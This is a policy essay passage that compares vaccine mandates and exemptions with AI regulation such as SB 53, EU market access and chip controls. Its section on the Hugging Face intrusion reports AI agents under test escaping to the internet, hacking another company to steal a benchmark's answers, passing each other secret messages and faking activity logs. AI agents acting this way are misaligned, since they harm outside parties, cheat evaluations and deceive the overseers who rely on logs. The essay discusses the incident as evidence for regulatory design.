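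These estimates depend heavily on the ceiling. The Delta variant was spreading that summer and might have frightened more people into vaccinating anyway, in which case the estimates overstate the certificates' effect. Oliu-Barton and colleagues checked their curve using synthetic control, with countries that had no certificate as the comparison. The results matched until September 22, but too few countries without certificates remained after that to check the last three months. They also say that their analysis can't establish causation directly.

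Other researchers reached different figures. Mills and Rüttenauer used synthetic control throughout, while Karaivanov and colleagues used time series methods, which project a country's own earlier trend. Oliu-Barton and colleagues quote both sets of results as percentage points of the population:

| Study | Period covered | France | Italy | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oliu-Barton and colleagues | Announcement to end of 2021 | 13.0 | 9.7 | 6.2 |
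| Mills and Rüttenauer | 20 days before the start to 40 days after | 12.8 | 6.6 | 2.5 (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Karaivanov and colleagues | Announcement to October 31, 2021 | 8.0 | 12.1 | 4.7 |

All three studies put Germany last, but they disagree about whether France or Italy gained more. The studies cover different periods, which explains only part of the disagreement. Karaivanov and colleagues credit Italy's certificate with a larger effect by October than Oliu-Barton and colleagues do by December. A certificate's measured effect can shrink over time if it brings forward vaccinations that would have happened later anyway, but the difference in methods could just as easily explain the gap.

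Mills and Rüttenauer's figures count doses rather than people. A University of Oxford press release, *COVID-19 certificates may boost vaccine uptake in countries with below average coverage*, gives their result for France as 127,823 extra doses per million people, or 12.8 per 100. Anyone who had two doses during the period counts twice, so the share of people persuaded to start vaccination could be smaller.

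The increase was greatest among people under 30. When a certificate was needed only for nightclubs and large events, it was greatest among those under 20. People responded most when they needed a certificate for something they wanted to do.

Surveys can be misleading about whether vaccine certificates increase vaccination. *The barriers, facilitators and association of vaccine certificates on COVID-19 vaccine uptake* (Zhu, Serhan and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 16 studies, mostly surveys, and found that 12 linked certificates to more vaccination. One linked them to less, in Russia, where people distrusted the QR codes. But *Effectiveness of COVID-19 Vaccination Mandates and Incentives in Europe* (Kuznetsova, Diago-Navarro and colleagues, 2022) found that the number of doses given rose after certificates were introduced in all four countries it studied (Russia, Greece, Norway and Spain).

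In *Assessing the impact of COVID-19 passes and mandates on disease transmission*, Natalia, Delporte and colleagues (2023) concluded from 45 studies that passes increased vaccination overall but not among people with strong beliefs against the vaccine.

### Why Germany's scheme moved fewer people

Germany's high initial vaccination rate can't fully explain its smaller gain from the scheme. When Germany announced the scheme, 62.5% of its population had already had a first dose, compared with 53.8% in France, so fewer undecided people were left to persuade. But Italy started from 61.6%, almost the same as Germany, and Oliu-Barton and colleagues estimate that its gain was about one and a half times Germany's.

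Design probably mattered too. The French and Italian governments each announced one national rule that covered most public venues. In Germany, states could suspend the rule while a district stayed below 35 new infections per 100,000 people in a week, according to the German Federal Government's *A contribution to the community that every individual can make*. Someone in a district with few infections could reasonably wait to see whether the rule would ever affect them. Enforcement also varied from state to state.

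Refusing was also easy. The German government paid for tests until October 11, so for about the first seven weeks an unvaccinated person could get into a restaurant with a free test that took little time. Most people can give up restaurants for a while more easily than they can give up their jobs, and the German effect became statistically distinguishable from zero only in late November, when the rule reached workplaces.

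Doubts about whether an access requirement will last can also weaken it. Five Spanish regions required certificates in the summer of 2021, and courts had struck down the requirement in all five by August 23. Eleven regions introduced certificates with court approval that December. Letta and colleagues looked for changes in the daily rate of first doses around each announcement. They found no clear effect from the first Spanish announcement, but after the reintroduction an extra 2% to 10% of the unvaccinated got a dose. In Italy, the first certificate and a later vaccine mandate for people over 50 produced gains of 3% to 11%.

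This evidence is weaker than it looks. Letta and colleagues chose the exact dates partly by looking for the point where the vaccination rate changed most, which makes an effect easier to find. Spain's reintroduction also came as infections were rising, and that alone may have led people to get vaccinated.

Austria changed its policy even faster. In November 2021 the government locked down unvaccinated people, then within days extended the lockdown to everyone and promised a universal mandate. Kuznetsova and colleagues associate the switch with about 3,000 fewer doses a day. They suggest that the rapid changes confused people and that many preferred to wait.

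### Why a test or recovery also counted

A certificate had to make a venue safer as well as encourage vaccination, and guests who had just tested negative or recently recovered were fairly low risk too. Accepting a negative test or proof of recovery also made the scheme less coercive, because nobody had to be vaccinated to eat out.

The three routes differed greatly in convenience. Under the EU certificate, vaccination counted for 270 days, recovery for 180, a PCR test for 72 hours and an antigen test for 24. Someone who needed the certificate every day would have to take about 90 PCR tests to cover the same period as one course of vaccination. People who refused vaccination could still gain access by testing repeatedly, but they had to pay for the tests once these were no longer free.

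In late 2021, Italy stopped accepting negative tests for many activities and introduced a "Super Green Pass" that required vaccination or recovery. Letta and colleagues found that this change had almost no effect on first doses, and they suggest that moderately hesitant people had already responded to the first certificate. Natalia and colleagues, however, cite an American study in which 13 jurisdictions with a vaccine mandate and no test option had higher first-dose coverage than 14 others. Some of those 14 had no mandate, so the study can't isolate the effect of the test option.

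An AI rule could also accept more than one kind of proof. A developer might show either that its model can't give expert help with weapons or that it has strong protections against such use. The first kind of proof resembles a negative test because it can expire quickly, for instance when the developer gives the model new tools or users find better ways to draw out its abilities. Recovery from infection has no useful counterpart, since no regulator should accept a past accident as evidence that a company is now safe.

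### The EU market

For AI developers, access to the EU market is the closest equivalent to school entry under a vaccine mandate. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their providers, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. These powers cover any company that offers such a model in the EU, including OpenAI and Anthropic, wherever its headquarters are. The AI Act's requirements include safety measures such as testing and security.

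But a developer can release a model in the EU without prior approval and keep earning from it until the Commission finds a fault and decides to intervene. This gives up much of the advantage of conditional access, because officials again have to look for violations. Under a vaccine mandate, the school turns away a child who has no vaccination record, so the parents have to act.

Denying a model access to the European market would also hurt Europeans. Excluding one child has little effect on a school, but European businesses that had built products on a frontier model would suddenly lose it and blame the Commission. A developer that expects this may doubt that the Commission would ever shut out a leading model, which would make the threat less effective.

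A company can also give up the EU and sell elsewhere. Meta did this on a small scale in 2024, when it withheld a version of its Llama model that handles images as well as text, citing the unpredictability of European regulation. Leaving costs a developer with many paying customers in Europe much more than it costs one funded by investors or by profits from another business. A developer with that kind of funding is much like the rich Australian families who could do without a childcare place.

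### Advanced chips and cloud computing

Governments can also restrict access much earlier, when developers obtain the computing power to train a model. The US government controls exports of the most advanced chips. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, requires licenses for those used in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese developers had been using Nvidia chips in overseas data centers without importing them.

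Losing this access could hurt a developer badly. Unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) say the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses the access entirely.

The rule does nothing to promote safety measures, though. Whether a data center needs a license depends on who uses the chips, so a Chinese developer can't escape the restriction by testing its models more carefully. The developer has a strong reason to find other chips or train more efficiently but no new reason to be careful, just as excluding children from school by nationality would not raise vaccination coverage.

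A government could let cloud companies rent large amounts of computing power only to developers with an audited safety plan. Renting allows more lasting control than selling chips, because a cloud company can cut off service at any time, while a developer keeps the chips it has bought.

Cloud companies would have a conflict of interest in denying computing power to developers that don't comply. Google rents out computing power and also trains frontier models. Microsoft and Amazon have invested heavily in developers that are also their cloud customers. By refusing service, a cloud company could lose one of its biggest accounts and damage its investment. German employers had much less at stake, and a third of them still failed to check consistently at first. An outside body would need to check that cloud companies enforced the rule. Even then, a developer with its own data centers could avoid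 them altogether.

### Government contracts

A government can require safety measures in its own contracts without a new regulator because, as the customer, it can refuse to buy from developers that don't comply. Those developers lose the government's business but can still sell to everyone else. The effect on a developer depends on how much of its revenue comes from the government and whether other customers treat government approval as a mark of quality.

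Existing and proposed American conditions mostly concern things other than safety measures. The July 2025 executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* requires agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). Neither condition would make a developer test for dangerous capabilities or protect its weights.

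Contracts that did require those measures could also benefit people outside the government. When American schools required one adolescent vaccine, uptake of others often rose as well, perhaps because the child was already at the clinic. Similarly, a developer that protects a model's weights to satisfy a federal agency also protects them for its other customers, provided it sells everyone the same model. If it builds a separate version for the government, other customers may not benefit.

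### Access before release

The harshest use of an AI gate so far came in June 2026. An executive order that month called for a voluntary framework to give the US government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), a Lawfare analysis, concludes that the United States now has a licensing system in practice.

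Anthropic lost 19 days of sales of its best products. Like a fine, the withdrawal cost the company money, but it also gave customers a reason to try a competitor. A developer deciding whether to cooperate with the voluntary framework now has to consider the risk of something similar. The case shows that the US government can stop sales within days, even for a leading American developer, though one case can't show how other companies will respond.

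It is less clear whether the gate requires a safety measure. Letting officials examine a model is a form of testing, but it improves safety only if they can find a danger and require the developer to fix it. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Parents can read the list of required vaccines long before they enroll a child, but developers can't prepare for a standard they don't know, and they may decide that they gain more from staying on good terms with officials than from safety research.

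The withdrawal also affected only one company, while its rivals kept selling. Developers have more reason to accept a delay if it also applies to their competitors. A published rule that delayed every top model by the same 30 days would do that, and would resemble the French and Italian certificates more than the German one.

A developer that wanted to avoid examination could decline to take part and risk a withdrawal, release a weaker model, or keep its best model for its own staff.

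### Models that never leave the company

A requirement that applies only at release doesn't affect a model that the company doesn't intend to release. Families can similarly avoid a school vaccine mandate by homeschooling, but they give up the school. A developer that doesn't release a model can still get much of its value, because staff can use it to write software and help design the next model. In the formula, A may therefore be close to V.

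Keeping a model off the market also protects other people less than keeping an unvaccinated child out of school. A child who stays home meets fewer classmates, so the school is safer even if the parents never change their minds. Keeping a model off the market prevents customers from misusing it, but a thief can still steal its weights, and a model that evades its developer's control could begin doing so on the company's own computers.

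A strict release gate might even add to the danger. If a company holds a model back, rivals take longer to learn about its new capabilities, unless someone outside the company tells them. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, that delay can make pacing unsustainable.

Training a frontier model is extremely expensive, so a company with no other income must eventually sell something to pay for it. The release gate therefore still gives such a company some reason to comply. It gives much less reason to Google or Meta, which can pay for internal models out of advertising revenue.

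Covering models used only inside a company requires an earlier checkpoint, and access to computing power is the most promising one. A company needs computing power to train and run a model, even if no outsider ever uses it. Making compliance a condition of renting computing power could therefore cover internal use, although it would miss developers that own their data centers.

Lawmakers can also impose duties that don't depend on release. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. A developer that ignores this requirement can face civil penalties but can go on using the model.

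## Narrowing exemptions

Some parents and developers can legally avoid a precaution through an exemption. Every US state grants a medical exemption when a clinician certifies that a vaccine would be unsafe for a particular child. Most also grant nonmedical exemptions.

An easy exemption can cancel a mandate's pressure, however much families value school. Exclusion costs a family V − A, the value of a school place minus the value of its best alternative. If an exemption costs E in time, money and trouble, a refuser will choose whichever is cheaper, so the penalty becomes:

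f = min(V − A, E)

When a parent only has to sign a form, E is close to zero, and so is the penalty. Complacent parents may sign too, since the form can take less time than a trip to the clinic.

Measles coverage needs to be about 96%, so only about 4% of children can go unvaccinated for any reason. Medical exemptions alone would fit easily within that margin. In 2015 the average state had given them to 0.3% of kindergartners, according to *The 2016 California policy to eliminate nonmedical vaccine exemptions* (Nyathi, Karpel and colleagues, 2019). Nonmedical exemptions averaged 2.2%, but reached 6.2% in one state and 21.9% in one California county.

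### The ladder of tightening

Governments tend to tighten exemptions in stages. *Eliminating nonmedical exemptions* (Attwell and Navin, 2023) explains that American mandates of the 1960s and 1970s steered parents toward vaccination without punishing those who refused. In the 2000s, some states began to require education sessions or extra paperwork for an exemption. Attwell and Navin consider the recent abolition of nonmedical exemptions a much more radical step, because the state then punishes non-vaccination directly.

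Requiring paperwork for exemptions raises E a little. In 2014, California began requiring parents to see a medical professional before getting a nonmedical exemption, and these exemptions dipped slightly that year. Such requirements mainly affect complacent parents, who no longer have an easy alternative to vaccinating. Committed refusers will attend the appointment and get the exemption.

Partial repeal removes one nonmedical exemption but leaves another available. Vermont abolished its philosophical exemption in 2015 but kept the religious one, so parents could claim that instead. Switching to another permitted way of not complying is substitution. Washington's 2019 repeal removed the personal exemption only for the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine.

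Repealing all nonmedical exemptions leaves only the medical exemption. The strength of the mandate then depends on how well the state controls medical certificates, and tightening that control is the last step.

### Full repeal in four states

*State Repeal of Nonmedical Vaccine Exemptions and Kindergarten Vaccination Rates* (Bald, Gold and Yang, 2025) provides the broadest evidence. It uses difference-in-differences to compare the four states that abolished nonmedical exemptions between 2015 and 2021 (California, New York, Maine and Connecticut) with states that kept them. The data cover school years from 2011 to 2023.

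Measles vaccination rose by 4.0 percentage points relative to the comparison states (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 4.9). Gains were similar for polio and for the diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine, but smaller for hepatitis B (2.8 points). Exemptions of all kinds fell by 3.2 points within three years.

Medical exemptions rose by only 0.4 points. If the estimates can be added together, nonmedical exemptions fell by about 3.6 points, and medical exemptions replaced about one in nine of those lost.

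An increase of 4.0 points is several times what Australia's childcare laws achieved and larger than the national fall in kindergarten measles coverage since 2019. Part of this increase is probably a decline the four states avoided rather than a rise above their earlier levels. Bald and colleagues conclude that repeal helped maintain coverage while hesitancy was growing elsewhere.

Outbreaks may also have caused some of the effect. California and New York both changed their laws after measles outbreaks, and frightened parents might have vaccinated more even without a new law. But fear from one outbreak is unlikely to explain gains across four states that changed their laws in different years.

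In Vermont and Washington, which repealed only part of their nonmedical exemptions, vaccination rose less and the gains did not last as well. Two states are too few to show why. One plausible reason is substitution, since parents who learn about the remaining exemptions can use them in later years.

### Why two California estimates disagree

Nyathi and colleagues studied California's repeal using synthetic control for the state as a whole and difference-in-differences to compare its counties with counties elsewhere.

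In the state analysis, measles vaccination rose by 3.3 percentage points, nonmedical exemptions fell by 2.4 and medical exemptions rose by 0.4. In the county analysis, coverage with all required vaccines rose by 4.3 points, nonmedical exemptions fell by 3.9 and medical exemptions rose by 2.4. Medical exemptions appear to have replaced about a sixth of the lost nonmedical ones in the state analysis and about three-fifths in the county analysis.

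Both analyses counted a medical exemption from any required vaccine, so the choice of vaccines can't explain this difference, though it might explain the different gains in coverage.

The likelier explanation is that the 2.4% figure describes the average county, because the regression appears to give a county with few children as much weight as Los Angeles. The law can't have moved 2.4% of all the state's kindergartners into medical exemptions, since the share with one rose from 0.2% to 0.7% across California in the two years after repeal.

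Medical exemptions rose far more in some small counties. In Plumas County (population 18,742), they rose from 1.0% to 10.3%. The regression may not include Plumas, since Nyathi and colleagues say they limited the data to counties of at least 65,000 people. But other researchers found the same pattern more widely, with medical exemptions rising most in counties that previously had the most personal belief exemptions.

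The state estimate is the better guide to how many Californian children switched, but the county estimate is more useful for judging outbreak risk. A 10% exemption rate in one place can let measles spread there even if the state average barely moves.

Counties with the lowest coverage before the law generally gained the most, and the number of counties below the level needed for herd immunity fell from 24 to 12. Some of these gains may be due to chance, because one unusual school year can change a small county's percentage a lot, and the next year will tend to be more normal. Between 2015 and 2017, coverage rose by 26 percentage points in Trinity County and fell by 6 in Sierra County, both of which have very few children.

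The state estimate also has a weakness. When Nyathi and colleagues repeated the calculation for states that had not copied California's law, North Dakota showed an even larger rise in measles vaccination, 3.6 points, and they found no new statewide policy to explain it. North Dakota had about 10,000 kindergartners and California about 521,000, so a chance swing of that size is much less likely in California.

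### Controlling doctors' certificates

Medical exemptions did not rise after New York State abolished nonmedical exemptions in June 2019. *School Vaccine Coverage and Medical Exemption Uptake* (Correira, Kamstra and colleagues, 2024) followed 3,632 schools outside New York City and found that medical exemptions fell by 0.1 percentage points. Vaccine coverage rose by 5.5 points in nonpublic schools and by 0.9 points in public schools, where it had started at almost 98%.

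Correira and colleagues had no comparison group, so they could compare coverage only with its trend before the law. They also could not count children who left school for homeschooling, and a school's coverage rises when unvaccinated children leave. Still, coverage had been falling for years and began rising as soon as the law took effect.

They suggest that New York's rules on medical exemptions explain the difference. Soon after repeal, the state clarified what counted as a medical exemption and required more rigorous documentation. California's repeal law, by contrast, let doctors grant exemptions for reasons that did not make vaccination unsafe, such as a family's medical history, so a parent who lost a personal belief exemption could look for a sympathetic doctor.

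California tightened its medical exemptions in 2019 with Senate Bill 276, which requires doctors to use a standard state form and lets the health department revoke exemptions that don't meet medical criteria. The department reviews exemptions from any doctor who writes five or more in a year, and from schools where vaccination coverage is below 95%. Officials can therefore focus on the cases where parents are most likely to be substituting medical exemptions for nonmedical ones, without examining every child's medical history.

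Australia's experience supports strict certification. *Medical exemptions to mandatory vaccinations* (Yap and Attwell, 2024) reports that new medical exemptions for children rose from 635 in 2014 to 1,401 in 2015. After the federal government ended nonmedical exemptions in 2016 and tightened the medical criteria, the number fell to 508 in 2017. These are simple counts without a comparison group, but if parents had substituted medical exemptions for nonmedical ones, the number would have risen.

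After the state of Victoria restricted childcare entry, it found that some doctors were granting fraudulent exemptions. In 2017 it stopped accepting doctors' letters and recognized only exemptions recorded on the national immunization register.

Deciding on vaccine exemptions puts doctors in an awkward position because the people asking are their patients. In one small Australian survey, 14 of 16 providers at specialist immunization clinics had felt pressure to exempt ineligible children. Yap and Attwell suggest that having a senior official approve each exemption, as South Australia did for COVID-19 vaccines, may take pressure off doctors.

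AI auditors could face similar pressure from the developers who pay them, and some proposed rules would let developers exempt themselves without an auditor. SB 1047, California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, originally asked developers to decide before training a model whether they could make a "positive safety determination" (LegiPlex). A later draft called the resulting exemption a limited duty exemption. It was like a medical exemption that parents could write themselves, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed removing it in 2024.

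### Conditional admission as a hidden exemption

Schools may also conditionally admit a child who has no exemption but has started a required vaccine series and isn't yet due for the next dose. This makes sense for a family that is catching up. But if the school never checks again, the child can stay enrolled without finishing the vaccines or getting an exemption approved.

California began teaching school administrators the rules on conditional admission in 2015, a year before repeal took effect. This training could have had effects in later years, so it may explain some of the gain that Nyathi and colleagues credit to repeal. They think the distortion is small.

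The studies' figures for coverage and exemptions help show how many children fall into neither group:

| Study | Vaccination coverage | Nonmedical exemptions | Medical exemptions | All exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bald and colleagues, four states | +4.0 (measles) | not listed | +0.4 | −3.2 |
| Nyathi and colleagues, state analysis | +3.3 (measles) | −2.4 | +0.4 | −2.0 (calculated) |
| Nyathi and colleagues, county analysis | +4.3 (all required) | −3.9 | +2.4 | −1.5 (calculated) |
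| Correira and colleagues, public schools | +0.9 (all required) | not listed | −0.1 | −1.0 |
| Correira and colleagues, nonpublic schools | +5.5 (all required) | not listed | −0.1 | −9.7 |

In the California state analysis, coverage rose by 1.3 percentage points more than exemptions fell. The two estimates were calculated separately and needn't match exactly, but the gap suggests that some newly vaccinated children had never had an exemption. Better control of conditional admission could explain that.

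In New York's nonpublic schools, exemptions fell by much more than vaccination rose. Averaged across schools, the share of pupils with neither an exemption nor all their vaccines rose from 6.0% in the year before repeal to 9.7% in 2021–22. Some of these pupils were probably catching up, because the law let children stay in school if they could show within 14 days that they were on track to comply, beginning with a first dose of each required vaccine.

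The share of pupils who were unvaccinated and had no exemption was 7.5% when every school counted equally, but 4.6% when every pupil did, because larger schools had lower rates. This group seems to have grown mainly in small private schools, where a few families can change the percentage a lot. An official who looked only at exemptions would have missed the growth, since exemptions were by then below 0.5% on either measure.

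AI laws also let companies operate on condition that they comply later. Developers whose models were on the EU market before August 2, 2025, have until August 2, 2027, to meet the AI Act's requirements. This grace period at least has a fixed end, after which officials can treat a missing safety measure as a violation.

### Exemptions in AI rules

Gaps in AI laws usually come from narrow definitions or size thresholds rather than explicit exemptions. For a developer that falls outside the rule, these have the same effect as an exemption.

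A medical exemption is justified because vaccination would harm the child or do no good. A nonmedical exemption mainly spares someone a precaution they would rather not take. The same test can help sort the gaps in AI rules, although several have elements of both:

| Carve-out | Current example | Closest vaccine counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Less computing power | SB 53 covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Medical, as long as smaller models are less dangerous |
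| Less revenue | SB 53's heaviest duties begin above $500 million a year | Neither, since it relieves cost |
| Open weights | The EU AI Act drops some documentation duties for open models without systemic risk | Partly medical |
| Already on the market | SB 53 requires release reports only for new or substantially modified models | Mostly nonmedical |
| Internal use | SB 53 requires no public release report for models that outsiders can't use | Nonmedical |
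| Incidents below a high level of harm | SB 53 leaves out most incidents in which nobody is hurt | Mostly nonmedical |
| A rival's weaker safeguards | Clauses in companies' own safety frameworks | Defended as medical, open to nonmedical use |

The SB 53 entries come from the text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of a database of AI legislation.

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Once people have copied the weights, the developer can't monitor their use or withdraw the model, so a duty to do either would achieve nothing. The developer can still test the model before release, and testing matters more than for other models because the release is irreversible. So an exemption for open-weight models is reasonable only for duties that depend on keeping control of the model. SB 53 gives them no general exemption, and it counts making a model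 available for others to copy or modify as deploying it.

Exempting models already on sale resembles the grandfather clauses in California, Maine and Connecticut, which let children keep existing nonmedical exemptions. New York's law had no such clause and applied to every pupil at once. An old model can become more dangerous when users find new ways to use it, though retesting an old, weak model may be pointless. SB 53 also leaves each developer to explain in its framework how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report.

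Some of the law's provisions more closely resemble medical exemptions. The law excludes risks from information that people could easily find elsewhere, since withholding that information would protect almost nobody. It also lets developers redact published documents to protect security, because disclosure could help an attacker. The developer itself certifies that a redaction is needed, but it must describe the reason and keep the unredacted text for five years.

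### The Hugging Face intrusion

In the summer of 2026, California's law did not cover an incident of the kind regulators worry about. While OpenAI was testing unreleased models, AI agents running on them exploited a software flaw and reached the internet without permission. They then hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test OpenAI had given them.

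About 700 agents took part in the attack, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). An outside investigation found that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs.

On August 10, an official at California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53, told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. The law recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

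- **Theft of or tampering with model weights** counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The hack caused neither.
- **Harm from a catastrophic risk** requires an incident on a scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage.
- **Loss of control** again counts only if someone dies or is hurt. OpenAI had lost control of the agents, but nobody was injured.
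- **Deception by a model** counts without injury if the model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. It must do so outside a test designed to produce that behavior, and in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

Faking activity logs comes closest to the last of these. OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking ability, which isn't obviously the same as testing whether agents would deceive OpenAI. A regulator could therefore have argued that the exclusion for tests did not apply. But the law does not say how much extra risk is "material", so a developer could decide that it has nothing to report.

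The requirement for actual harm was a political choice. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists changes made to address opponents' concerns, including limiting certain types of incident to those that cause harm. If loss of control was one of those types, the earlier version would probably have covered the intrusion. Opponents also secured the removal of independent audits, and the law came to require confidential summaries for the state instead of public risk assessments of internal models.

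There are good reasons not to report everything. Models often behave unexpectedly in tests, and developers would learn less if they had to notify the government whenever a model tried to cheat. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Pho that the law was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. But when a model breaks into another company's systems, the incident is more than a test result because an outsider has suffered the consequences.

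The public learned of the hack because OpenAI voluntarily disclosed it, and Anthropic and Meta soon reported unauthorized access by their own systems. A mandate is needed for companies that would prefer not to disclose such incidents. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation.

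OpenAI's approach to legal compliance left room for the same gap before the hack. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, applies risk assessments to models released outside the company but only "in some cases" to internal ones. A law that applies only after people are injured can record the damage but does little to prevent it, like a school that checks for measles vaccination only after an outbreak.

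### When one developer's refusal excuses another

Some companies have also written exemptions into their own safety policies. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the AI policy research organization GovAI, finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon indicated that they consider their models' risk relative to competitors' models. A company might therefore weaken its safeguards if a rival releases a similar model with weaker ones.

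In April 2025, OpenAI said explicitly that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon afterward.

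The argument for such a clause resembles the argument for a medical exemption in that the precaution may no longer do any good. If a rival already gives everyone access to a dangerous capability, refusing to offer it may protect nobody, and customers might move to the less careful company.

But a second unsafe model often does add risk. It gives thieves another set of weights to steal, and its failures may differ from those of the first. The company also makes the judgment itself and stands to gain customers by relaxing its safety measures, whereas a parent seeking a medical exemption needs a doctor to agree.

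These clauses also work in the opposite direction from the vaccination game, in which other families' refusals give a parent more reason to vaccinate. When a rival drops a safeguard, a developer with this kind of clause has an excuse to do the same, and a third company may then cite both. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective would slow such a decline, but wouldn't necessarily stop it if each company stayed only slightly more protective than the last.

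SB 53 does little to prevent this. It requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so a developer that uses a clause in its framework still complies. A company can also rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. OpenAI was rewriting its main safety document after the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), so the 2025 clause may be changed or removed.

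A law could set a minimum that no framework may go below, whatever competitors do. A developer that thought a safeguard had become pointless could ask a regulator to lift it for everyone. The regulator, which doesn't profit from the decision, would then make it, much as a health department does when it reviews a doctor's certificate.

### Substitution after a gap closes

One case already shows how a developer might avoid a rule by changing how it describes a model. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, from the newsletter Model Republic, recounts that xAI had set itself a limit based on MASK, a test of how often a model lies. xAI then released a coding model that scored 71.9%, well above the limit, and said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. The limit was voluntary, so xAI broke no law. Under a mandate, drawing such a distinction could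 be like a parent switching from a philosophical exemption to a religious one.

Closing other gaps could lead developers to make different changes:

- If the state lowers the revenue threshold, a company might move its model into a separate firm. SB 53 already makes this harder by counting the revenue of affiliates.
- If the law covers every model above a certain amount of computing power, a developer might train a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. SB 53 counts the computing power used for a model's original training and later modifications, but does not clearly count what went into the larger model.
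- If release triggers more duties, a developer might give business partners early access and call it evaluation. SB 53 does not treat access mainly for development or evaluation as deployment.
- If incident reports no longer require an injury, a company might dispute whether the danger was serious enough to count.

These effects are possible but have not been observed. In the American vaccine studies, most parents who lost a nonmedical exemption did not obtain a medical one, which is somewhat reassuring. A developer, however, has lawyers and engineers who can redesign a product to fall outside a legal definition. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that only five to eight companies fall under SB 53's rules for large developers, so a single company that avoided a rule would be an eighth to a fifth of the group.

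New York's experience suggests tightening the remaining exemptions when the main one closes, before people learn to use them. In an AI law, that would mean covering internal models and broadening the definition of an incident at the same time. The regulator would also need to decide disputed cases itself. Under SB 53, a large developer can propose its own schedule for sending the state its internal risk summaries, and can decide what to redact.

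### Why small developers may still need an exemption

Removing every exemption would be a mistake, because fixed compliance costs take a larger share of a small company's revenue. Suppose that audits, lawyers and testing cost $2 million a year whatever a company's size. That is 0.4% of revenue for a developer at California's $500 million threshold, but 20% for one with revenue of $10 million. Some small companies would close or sell themselves to a larger competitor.

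In SB 53's findings, California's legislators called for tracking the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". After opposition, they raised the revenue threshold from $100 million in an earlier draft to $500 million. In *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, Reason Foundation praises the law's narrow scope but thinks the definition of a frontier model needs work.

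Exempting a company with a weak model does the public little harm, just as a medical exemption for a few children barely affects herd immunity. Regulators can also grant the exemption without trusting the company's promises, provided they can verify how much computing power it used.

Revenue is a poorer guide to danger. A startup with billions of dollars from investors can train a powerful model before it has sold anything. SB 53 partly accounts for this. A developer with less than $500 million in revenue that exceeds the computing threshold must still report critical incidents, publish basic information about each new model and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But it doesn't have to publish a safety framework or summarize its risk assessments, the duties most likely to reveal a danger before anyone is hurt.

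The computing threshold will also become less reliable as developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing power. SB 53 acknowledges that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in the future. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and its developers. Only the legislature can change them, because another concession to opponents removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers.

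A better exemption would depend mainly on what a model can do. A small company could use a short, inexpensive test to show that its model lacks the most dangerous capabilities. If the model passed, the company would be exempt from the heavier duties until it released a substantially more capable one. A small company whose model failed would have to take the same precautions as a large company, perhaps with public help to pay for them.

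## Fines and withheld payments

Without an exemption, a family or a company can still refuse and accept the penalty. Some governments fine people who don't comply, and others withhold payments they would otherwise receive. Financial penalties are milder than exclusion in one respect, because the child can stay in school and the developer can keep selling its products. Whether they change behavior depends on how the expected loss compares with the gain from refusing.

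### When a penalty deters

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard theory of deterrence in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Let G be the gain from not complying, F the size of the penalty, and p the probability of having to pay it. Someone who cares only about the average outcome complies when:

p × F > G

The probability p covers every step between the violation and the payment. The authority has to notice the violation, decide to act, win any appeal and collect the money. If each step succeeds nine times in ten, p is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66.

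A fine of F deters someone who would gain G by not complying only if they think the probability of paying it is above G/F. Suppose a parent would pay €50 to avoid the trouble of a vaccination appointment. A €100 fine is enough if the parent thinks the chance of paying it is above one half. A €40 fine is not enough even if the parent is certain to pay it, because it is less than €50.

In the vaccination game, the penalty f that a mandate adds is p × F. A small fine can therefore persuade complacent parents to vaccinate if they expect to pay it, but a committed refuser's G may be larger than any fine a government would charge.

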